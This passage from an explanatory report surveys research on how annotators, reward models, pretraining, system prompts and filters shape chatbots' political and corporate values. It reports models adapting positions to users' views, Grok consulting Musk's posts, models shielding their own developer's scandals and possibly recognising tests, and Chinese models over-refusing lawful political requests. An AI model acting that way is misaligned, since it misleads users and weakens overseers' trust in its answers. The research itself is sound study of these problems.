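Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 4.7 points better on the same measure than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. In each case, the model with the better score was trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly.

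These differences are modest, and they don't mean that liberals or women have better values. Stricter raters may give a model clearer examples of what to avoid. Calling a lower toxicity score an improvement also assumes a shared standard of toxicity, which the groups did not have. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, so a company that hired by demographic label could only roughly predict how its raters would judge.

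How the researchers combined the ratings also mattered. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote. If two of three raters find an answer harmless and the third finds it toxic, a majority vote discards the third rating. But keeping every rating also left about three times as many examples to train on, which may account for part of the gain. The 53% is a relative figure, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps of 3 to 5 percentage points between groups.

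In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM to test whether a representative panel's preferences make a better training set than those of everyone who happened to take part. They chose 145 participants by sortition, the kind of controlled lottery used to fill citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match the US adult population on seven attributes, including age, religion and education, with each category's share within a tenth of its target. The researchers trained Llama models on the panel's preferences and compared them with models trained on the full pool's.

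The researchers judged the results against 75 principles that an earlier project had collected from a representative sample of Americans. The panel's model came first under all six methods they used to turn comparisons into a ranking. By this measure, about a tenth of the participants gave better guidance than the whole pool. The advantage grew with model size, though the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

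Sana and colleagues also tried keeping everyone's data and weighting each participant by their chance of being selected for the panel. A participant with a 50% chance counted five times as much as one with a 10% chance. This worked better than using the unweighted data but not as well as using the panel. Under both methods, participants did not gain influence by supplying more comparisons. If the ordinary training counted every comparison equally, some of the improvement may come from this difference.

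What counted as "representative" also depended on the researchers' choices. They set no quota for political affiliation, and they let people from other countries fill American quotas if those people matched on traits such as age and religion. They trained their main models on a single draw of the lottery, so another draw might have produced a different result.

Survey answers are a cheaper way to represent a group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes preference pairs for 13 American groups, such as Republicans or people with high incomes. In each pair, the preferred reply supports the group's most common survey answer and the rejected reply supports a different one. If 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third, the preferred reply always supports the first. The method also leaves out questions where all the groups being compared have the same most common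 answer. A model trained on such data could make each group seem more united, and the groups further apart, than they are.

### Deciding whose votes are good enough

Companies can also change a panel after it has submitted its ratings, by removing annotators whose work looks unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that unreliable ratings are a real problem. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. One PRISM participant saw the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

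Ghafouri and colleagues found similar swings in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated each of 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, annotators' two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

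It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. In the main text, participants gave conflicting scores to 20% of near-identical pairs in PRISM, but in an appendix table the figure is 55% for a much larger set of pairs at the same similarity threshold. If the larger set includes different models' answers to one prompt, different scores would be normal.

According to the paper's abstract, removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. The appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers split the *PluriHarms* annotators into more and less consistent halves, and the 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings. Discarding the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

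To reach each verdict, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite rules for filtering annotators.

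Even an 11% change gives whoever sets the rule considerable power, because it shifts the results in one direction. The more consistent annotators judged prompts more harmful, so a chatbot trained on their votes would presumably refuse more often than one trained on the other half's votes.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 more consistent annotators consider a prompt harmful, but only 15 of the 50 less consistent ones do. That is 45% of all 100, and a majority of a random panel of five will consider the prompt harmful about 40% of the time. If a vendor removes the less consistent half, the share rises to 60% and the panel will call the prompt harmful about 69% of the time. The vendor hasn't told anyone how to vote or changed any labels, and it can honestly describe the removal as quality control.

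The measure of consistency is open to dispute. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and checked whether a person's ratings varied less within a theme than across random sets of prompts. They did not ask annotators the same question twice. For example, two annotators might each rate two prompts about child safety and two about finance. One gives 90 to both child-safety prompts and 10 to both finance prompts. The other gives 90 to one prompt in each theme, because it asks for something dangerous, and 10 to the other. The second annotator looks inconsistent by this measure, but may have read the prompts more carefully. *PluriHarms* deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so a buyer who filtered annotators by this measure might discard people for noticing the difference.

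Annotators' age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company can't use them to hire more reliable annotators. It has to judge annotators by their votes, and any rule for doing so can favour some opinions over others. Asking a few questions twice, as the Venezuelan platforms did, would be fairer to people with unpopular opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a trained reward model.

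### What feedback cannot easily change

Even a company that controls all the preference ratings doesn't fully control the reward model, because the model starts with biases from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. In earlier work on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

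Psychologists would class these words under communion, which concerns relationships with others, and agency, which concerns individual goals and achievement. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma. The underlying language models already showed this difference, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

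Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models to test whether preference data could remove the difference. They used the same data and settings for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed in the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In separate runs on another dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data generally brought the models closer. The researchers concluded that mitigating the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more.

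That figure isn't a general threshold. In a further test, the gap between Alibaba's Qwen and the other two models remained after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because their developers had used a technique that preserves more of the original model.

Large developers can collect this much data. OpenAI got at least 198,000 comparisons from the rankings for InstructGPT, but a university team or a small public panel may not reach 100,000. The inherited preference can also affect a chatbot twice, first through the reward model's scores and again through the answers the chatbot gave before reinforcement learning, because the drift penalty keeps its later answers close to those.

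An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose annotators are evenly divided between an answer about freedom and one about love, so the rewards should be equal. The chatbot initially favours freedom by four to one, and the reward model has inherited a gap of 0.5 in the same direction. With a penalty strength of 0.5, ideal training multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so the chatbot ends up favouring freedom by about eleven to one, even though the annotators expressed no overall preference.

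This limits control through feedback, but mostly for values that nobody is trying to change. The datasets in these experiments were general collections that didn't focus on love or freedom. A government that wanted a chatbot to avoid one subject could supply thousands of comparisons about it, and might need far fewer than 100,000. To check their measuring method, the researchers made a Gemma model favour ten words about authority by training it directly on them. The tests also used single words, and long answers may depend less on these habits.

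A developer that builds on someone else's model therefore makes a choice about values before it hires an annotator. It may also mistakenly attribute to its annotators a preference that came from the pretraining text.

### Letting the public write the principles

Other experiments keep the same base model and change the rules. This is easiest with AI feedback, and in 2023 Anthropic tried it with rules from the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

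Anthropic's team removed duplicates, combined similar ideas and reworded the results as instructions for a model. This produced the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used as their yardstick. Anthropic estimated that about half of the ideas overlapped with those in its own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the chatbot should do, while Anthropic's tended to describe what it should avoid.

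Anthropic then trained one model with the public's principles and another with its own. The two models did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. Another test measured whether the models relied on stereotypes when a question didn't contain enough information to answer it. The model trained with the public's principles showed less bias on nine social characteristics, including disability and age. The two models had similar results on a test that compares models' opinions with those of American political groups.

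The experiment shows that changing who writes the principles can produce a measurably different model without making it less capable. It doesn't show which principle reduced the bias, because Anthropic replaced the whole list. The models' similar politics may result from how Anthropic selected the statements. Polis had identified two groups of participants with different opinions, and Anthropic kept statements that had support in both. This excluded the questions on which the choice of author would matter most, including proposals to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and to put individual liberty above collective welfare.

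The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights. It did not replace its own list of principles with the rest of the public's.

### Comparing a specification with public opinion

In August 2025, OpenAI tested whether people's choices among AI answers matched the rules in its *Model Spec*, rather than asking people to write rules. More than 1,000 people from several countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their reasons. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the specification. Where the two rankings differed, the company looked for patterns in people's explanations and drafted possible changes to the *Model Spec*.

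OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the specification. It accepted some proposed changes, largely as clarifications, and deferred others. It declined to allow more political content tailored to particular groups, citing the risk of targeting people on a large scale. It also held back a proposal to permit erotica for consenting adults, which it said fitted its general position but needed more research and product work.

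The reported agreement depends on how a model interpreted the document. If the model misunderstood a rule, OpenAI could mistake the error for a difference between the public and the specification. The model could also produce misleading agreement. Developers train such models on human preferences, so it might rank answers as most people would even where the specification doesn't cover the question or supports a different ranking. Human readers who knew the document well could check the model's rankings for both errors.

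The choice of answers also limited what OpenAI's exercise could reveal. Zhang and colleagues found that models leave out values that many people hold, and participants who saw four similar answers could not reveal a disagreement about anything the answers had in common. OpenAI also did not publish a comparison of models trained with the old and new text, so the exercise shows how the company revised a document but not how the revision affected a model. Anthropic's exercise did measure the effect of a different document on a model.

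Governments have also consulted the public about AI. In 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs brought together several hundred citizens online to discuss AI and false information. They recommended ways to regulate online platforms, so the exercise did not test how rules written by the public would change a chatbot.

### What participants cannot decide

A sceptic could say that these exercises let companies claim the public's authority while keeping all the power. Both companies chose the participants, the question and the method of counting. Anthropic recruited only Americans, and favoured people with some knowledge of AI after a pilot produced many off-topic suggestions. It supplied the first statements for people to vote on and moderated the ones they added. OpenAI selected the prompts and the answers, used its own model for the comparison, and decided afterwards which proposals to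 adopt. In Coyne's terms, participants gave evidence but had no authority, because neither company had agreed in advance to follow their views.

Critics are right about who made the final decision, but some of these choices were hard to avoid. Somebody has to write the first question, and an unmoderated website soon fills with spam. Sponsors also had less control over the outcome than over the procedure. About half of the list that Anthropic's participants produced differed from the company's own, which suggests that the company did not steer them to its opinions.

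A sponsor sometimes has good reason to refuse what participants ask for. Tailored political messages can harm people who never took part in the study, and a thousand users can't consent on behalf of an electorate. Refusals are harder to defend when the sponsor has a stake in the outcome. Neither exercise asked the public whether a chatbot should criticise the company that made it, or how much weight to give the company's legal risks, though these are the questions on which a developer's judgement most needs an outside check.

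Publication helps more than the sponsors' good intentions because it lets outsiders try other ways of counting the public's input. Anthropic published the public's principles, and OpenAI released its participants' rankings. Sana and colleagues could interpret Anthropic's 75 principles in their own way without asking the company's permission. Outsiders can't do the same with Apple's revised guidelines or the examples that a Chinese firm gives its annotators.

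A company could give participants more power by promising in advance to adopt any proposal that reaches a set level of support, or to publish its reasons for each refusal. The first promise would give the public authority over part of the specification, while the second would leave the decision with the company but make an unwelcome result harder to ignore.

### The experiment nobody has reported

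None of these experiments changed a rule in a company's or a government's real rating guidelines, had human annotators rate under both versions, and compared the models trained on their judgements. Anthropic came closest by changing the principles that a model applied. In other work from 2023, it found that a single principle about doing what is best for humanity could make large models fairly harmless, although detailed lists gave finer control over particular harms. Both results concern AI feedback, and human annotators may not follow a rule as closely as a model does.

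A researcher could randomly divide annotators into two groups and show both the same prompts and answers. One group would receive a general instruction to be fair, and the other would receive the same instruction plus xAI's warning about "woke ideology" or the Chinese standard's rule on the national image. Training the same base model separately on each group's votes would show how much the added rule affected the finished chatbot. Repeating the test with a second base model would show how much that effect depended on pretraining.

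Cost is an obstacle for universities. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per preference, 100,000 comparisons for each of two groups would cost at least $200,000, though a test confined to one subject might need far fewer. Developers already pay for most of the data such a test needs. When a developer updates its guidelines, it could have some of its raters keep using the old rules for a few weeks. Comparing the two groups' labels would show how much the new rules changed the raters' choices, at little extra cost and before the company trained anything.

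## Do finished models reflect the values of their makers?

Because no developer has published a test of its own rating guidelines, outsiders have to infer their effects from finished products. In an audit, they ask a chatbot chosen questions and compare its answers with the opinions of its makers or of some part of the public. Even a close match does not show what caused it. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of what they do, so an observer usually cannot tell which step produced an answer. Pretraining, post-training, the system prompt and web search can all shape an answer, and a developer can also add a classifier that blocks some requests before they reach the model, or a filter that changes the answer before the user sees it.

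### Comparisons that narrow down the cause

Researchers can eliminate some of these explanations by comparing two systems that differ in as few ways as possible.

| Comparison | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model and finished model | Total effect of post-training | Whether preference data or example answers caused it |
| Downloaded model and the developer's own service | Effect of system prompts, filters and web search | Whether both run the same version of the model |
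| One model with different system prompts | Effect of the prompt | Anything that training had already fixed |
| A service before and after an update | That the developer changed something | What it changed |
| A reward model's scores for different answers | Which answers the training would encourage | Whether annotators or pretraining produced the scores |

Suppose a developer has been through a scandal, and 90 of 100 answers about the company from the pretrained version of its model mention it. The scandal comes up in 60 answers from the finished version, downloaded and run without a system prompt, and in 10 from the chatbot on the developer's website. Post-training then accounts for the drop from 90 to 60, and something in the website's prompts, filters or search accounts for the drop from 60 to 10. Outsiders can't make this comparison for ChatGPT or Claude because their model files are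 private.

### The shift after human feedback

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with models tuned on human feedback in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by Pew Research, an American polling organisation. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave to every option, then compared these probabilities with how 60 American demographic groups had answered.

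Their score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far the model's probability would have to move along the options to match the group's answers. A model scores 1 only if it has the same split as the group. Suppose a group splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". If a model puts all its probability on the first option, that probability would have to move an average of one step out of a possible three, so the model scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, even though the first option is the group's most common answer.

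The pretrained models best matched people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. OpenAI's tuned text-davinci-003 matched both very conservative people and liberals less well than the pretrained davinci did, but the drop in score was about twice as large for very conservative people (from 0.772 to 0.661) as for liberals (from 0.774 to 0.721). Both scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, as it did for approval of Joe Biden, while even groups with strong views disagree among themselves.

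The groups that gained in relative terms resembled the contractors who had trained InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. This suggests that the models may have learned the contractors' opinions, but Santurkar and colleagues warned against drawing that conclusion because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the people behind its commercial models. Human feedback also does not always move a model towards liberals' opinions. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the pretrained ones, and even OpenAI's tuned models gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion.

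### Opinions in the reward model

A reward model gives a more direct view of what feedback training encourages. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) gave seven open reward models the same kind of survey question, paired with each possible answer, and recorded the rewards. Yang then converted the rewards into probabilities using an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula, which takes e to the power of each answer's reward and divides it by the sum of these values for all the answers. Finally, Yang compared the probabilities with people's actual answers.

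The reward models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked badly. This is nearly the reverse of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models and resembles their result for pretrained ones. Inherited biases like those Christian and colleagues measured could explain the resemblance. The method could also contribute, because similar rewards produce an almost even split, which fits any group whose members disagree a lot.

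The seven models ranked income groups in almost the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91, but the correlation for education was only 0.42, so the finding on education is less secure. How well a model matched people overall depended more on the model than on the group. Some of the variation between models may be an artefact, since doubling every reward changes the shares without changing which answer scores highest.

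Yang also tried prompting the reward models to judge as a member of a chosen group would. One prompt described the person, another told the model to answer as that person, and a third gave the person's answer to an earlier survey question. None of them reliably helped, and most models matched the target group better without any prompt. A developer that wanted to represent older people would probably need new preference data rather than just a prompt. But most of Yang's results date from the third quarter of 2024 and come from open research models, so newer commercial reward models may respond better to such prompts.

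### What questionnaires miss

Survey questions are an awkward way to measure a chatbot's politics because changing the wording or the order of the options can change the answer, and a fixed list of options forces a choice the chatbot might otherwise avoid. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) acknowledges that political orientation tests have their own biases and that forced choices do not reflect ordinary use, so it combines several measures. Earlier, Santurkar and colleagues repeated their tests with other prompt formats and reordered options and got similar results, but they left open whether the same opinions would appear in conversation.

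Recent results give reason for doubt. Timoneda cites Sakhawat and colleagues, who found that 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular test. Timoneda also cites Barmettler, who found that most models lean left on questionnaires but vote like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. A developer's instructions can also interfere with a test. xAI's system prompt for Grok 4, which *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces, allowed the model to ignore a format that a user imposed on a subjective political question, so a multiple-choice test of Grok 4 with that prompt would partly measure the effect of the instruction.

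In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, instead of asking the models for their opinions. Each model wrote in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. The researchers then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively the writer seemed to regard the person described. They averaged the ratings for people with similar politics, such as supporters of the European Union.

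American models prompted in English portrayed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese models portrayed Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Language explains some of this, since the same model's portraits changed with the language of the prompt. But models from the same country also differed when prompted in the same language. Among American models in English, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive values, while Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's portrayed people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups more favourably than Baidu's did. The researchers suggest that Baidu aims its model at the Chinese market, and that Alibaba may want its model to beat Western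 ones on international leaderboards. These motives would be commercial rather than ideological.

The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, although few people would expect Anthropic and xAI to share an ideology. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' views independently and say they did not try to identify causes. Differences between companies could come from the text they chose for pretraining as easily as from their annotators. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, also acknowledged to Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be small in isolation.

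### The same chatbot with different users

Timoneda tested whether a chatbot's politics depend on who is asking. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned opinion before asking a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI models scored the replies, and the main results held using either model's scores alone. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it only described both sides.

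By that definition, five of the six systems refused at least 76% of the time on abortion. Google's Gemma refused in all 900 answers. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 7% of the time. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The tuned models in the 2023 survey tests refused as little as 1 or 2% of the time, so the multiple-choice format of those tests had hidden refusal, which has become the most common response.

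All six systems readily adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy rather than an inability to take sides. Feedback may cause some of the adaptation, because annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. If so, a chatbot can give liberal answers to one person and moderate answers to another even though no one at the company chose either position.

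### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk has publicly complained about Grok's answers and promised to change them, which gives researchers dates to check. When Grok answered that misinformation and disinformation were the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). A single answer can change by chance, but Musk's promise makes that less likely here. If xAI did make the change overnight, it almost certainly didn't use new annotations, which take much longer to collect.

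Several documented changes to Grok were made through its system prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a February 2025 instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee and said Musk was not involved. In May, after what xAI called an unauthorised change, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI then promised to publish its prompts. In early July, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Days later Grok praised Hitler, and xAI withdrew that instruction for about a week. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

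To measure the effect of these prompts, the *New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. In one example, reported in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the 16 May prompt, but said the left when given the July prompt. By 11 July, the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion (figures summarised in FlowingData, 2025).

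The newspaper also tested the version that xAI sells to businesses, which does not include these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is strong evidence that the prompts caused the slant on X. It also suggests that xAI's annotators, despite their instructions about "woke ideology", had not moved the underlying model far from its competitors by mid-2025. The annotators may still have had some effect, but detecting it would require comparing Grok with a version trained without their instructions.

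In June 2025, Musk also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Czopek found that the replies included denials that second-hand smoke exists. If xAI used such material, it would have affected the model through the training text rather than through annotators' preferences.

Grok 4, released that July, sometimes looked up its owner's opinions before answering. AFP confirmed this with a question about colonising Mars, as reported in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison saw Grok search for Musk's posts on Israel and Gaza before answering "Israel". Another user saw it search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine", according to Ars Technica's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*. The system prompt contained no instruction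 to consult Musk. Ars Technica reports that Willison thinks Grok inferred from xAI's ownership that Musk's views were relevant. If he is right, Musk influenced the answer even though nobody had written a rule or labelled a comparison to make Grok consult him.

More recent evidence suggests that the model itself changed. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer adapted to liberal users on abortion but still adapted to conservatives. Its average position hardly changed, so an audit that ignored the user's identity would have missed the difference. Timoneda used xAI's programming interface, where the instructions for Grok on X probably did not apply, so retraining is a more likely cause than a new prompt. But retraining can involve new text, example answers, human preferences or AI feedback, and xAI laid off at least 500 of its tutors between the two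 releases.

Grok also writes Grokipedia, xAI's rival to Wikipedia. Its article on masculism says that the movement's core claims "draw on verifiable statistics rather than ideology alone", while Wikipedia cites scholars who consider the movement anti-feminist. *What did Elon change?* (2025) takes such edits as a sign that the writing instructions have an ideological bent. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of a governor who signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia introduces the governor as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally. Selected passages like these can show that an article is slanted, but they are poor evidence about annotators, because a writing instruction could produce the same wording.

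### Bad news about the developer

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are gentler about their own developer's scandals. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked, for example, whether a story was correct or how it reflected on the chief executive. Other models then scored the answers for language, content and completeness.

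Some companies' scandals are milder than others', and some models give kinder answers about every company, so the researchers adjusted for both. In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean kinder answers, company A's models average 0.60 on stories about A and 0.50 on the rest. Other companies' models average 0.55 and 0.50 on the same stories. A's models score 0.10 higher on stories about A, but other companies' models also score 0.05 higher on them, so the partiality of A's models is 0.05.

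| Developer | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The effect is clear for the first four companies and absent for the others. A user would hardly notice a partiality of 0.036 in one conversation, though it could matter over millions. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. The developers may have reduced the problem, or newer models may recognise tests and behave differently. In at least 23 answers about stories that broke after their training data ended, two Claude models suggested that they might be facing a test or a fabricated document.

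Finke and Casper don't know what caused the bias. A company could have deliberately trained its models to protect its reputation, or done so accidentally, for instance by including employees' writing in the training text. The models could also have developed the bias on their own. The researchers cite a passage in Claude's constitution about avoiding reputational harm to Anthropic as possible evidence of intent. But that passage concerns harm from Claude's own actions, and the constitution also says Claude should be candid about Anthropic, so the passage is weak evidence that the bias is deliberate.

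The model's assigned identity may be part of the explanation. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers used the system prompt to tell models who they were, sometimes falsely. The models associated good words more strongly with the company behind their assigned identity, even when that identity was Kingo, a fictional model made by a fictional company, Ramp AI. No annotator had rewarded praise for Ramp AI, so the preference did not require feedback about that company. Repeating the news-story test with false identities would show whether assigned identity also affects how models treat scandals.

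Results also vary with the task. In a test from *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post that named an AI company, then estimated the probability that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most tasks, by 2035. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not give higher estimates when the post named OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the post named Google.

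The leaked guidelines provide little evidence linking these results to annotators. Apple's guidelines reportedly had a category for the company's own brand, but neither study's published results cover an Apple model. xAI's models showed the most partiality in the news-story test, but the reported excerpts from its tutors' instructions concern politics and tone and include no instruction to protect xAI or Musk.

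## Do finished models reflect the interests of governments?

A chatbot that refuses to help with Chinese politics may be protecting the Chinese government, or it may refuse political requests about any country. To tell these explanations apart, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the place. Each request had three versions, which named Chinese cities such as Beijing and Shanghai, cities in a foreign democracy such as Washington and Atlanta, or invented towns. Each setting had 72 requests, all for help with lawful, non-violent political activity.

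### The same request in different countries

Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of requests about China, 24.0% of requests about a foreign democracy and 28.5% of requests about invented towns. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but it refused to do the same for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution cannot explain the gap of 62 percentage points between China and the foreign democracy.

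The requests also varied in whether the user wanted to express an opinion or organise other people, and in whether the user supported or opposed the government. Liu and colleagues took the distinction between expressing and organising from political science research on Chinese social media, which had found that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people act together. A model that follows the same logic should be more likely to refuse requests to organise people, even in support of the government. The table gives the Chinese models' refusal rates across all three settings.

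| User's position | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusals by 30 points for the government's supporters, 24 points for its opponents, and only 8 points for non-political activities.

The models were also stricter than the censors in the earlier research, since they refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. Yet when the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly labelled 95.2% of this criticism as not organising anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may restrict too much because they face a larger penalty for allowing a forbidden answer than for refusing a permitted one. China's annotation standard gives vendors a similar reason for caution.

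Four American models also refused more requests about China: 22.9%, compared with none about the foreign democracy and 0.3% about the invented towns. They therefore show more than a third of the Chinese models' 62-point gap. The American models' refusals may serve to protect users, because someone who organises a protest in China risks arrest. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since organising raised the American models' refusal rate by about 7 points for the government's supporters and 22 points for its opponents. The Chinese models' refusals did not show this larger increase for opponents.

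Liu and colleagues warn that their results do not show that Chinese law caused the refusals, because models from different countries differ in training data, design and company choices as well as regulation. Their comparison of whole groups of models was also inconclusive. They matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful requests on other subjects, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political ones. But about 17 of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese" produce a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini. The evidence from changing the city is much better, because that test compares each model with itself.

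### DeepSeek on its own service and on Amazon's

Liu and colleagues counted a block by a company's filter as a refusal, so their figures don't separate what a model learned from the effects of the filter. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, came closer to separating the two by testing DeepSeek-R1 on both DeepSeek's own service and Amazon's. They asked these two versions and six other systems 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics and 100 on sensitive American topics.

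Researchers used two methods to measure how much each system's answers differed from the others'. One method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates the average distance from the other systems' answers. The other has an AI model rate each answer on a scale from objective to openly censored, then compares the rating with the median for the other systems. By both measures, DeepSeek's own service diverged on the Chinese topics, but the Amazon version did not. Neither diverged on the American topics.

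This suggests that something about DeepSeek's service, such as a filter or a system prompt, caused much of the difference. Arbabi and Kerschbaum measured distance from the answers of a comparison group of mostly Western models, not from the truth. They acknowledge that a group of Chinese models might have given a different result.

Other researchers have found restrictions in the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone can download. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites 2025 research in which R1's restrictions persisted across languages and carried over to smaller models trained on its answers. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) tested one of these smaller models. Human reviewers judged that 78% of its answers to sensitive questions in Chinese contained Communist Party propaganda. DeepSeek's website filter could not have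 caused this, because Frank used the publicly available weights.

Both findings can be true, because a developer can train restrictions into a model and then add a filter that catches more. Amazon's customers would get the model with the trained restrictions but without the filter. China's companion standard on generative AI gives companies a reason to train restrictions into their models, because its tests apply to a model's output before any filtering.

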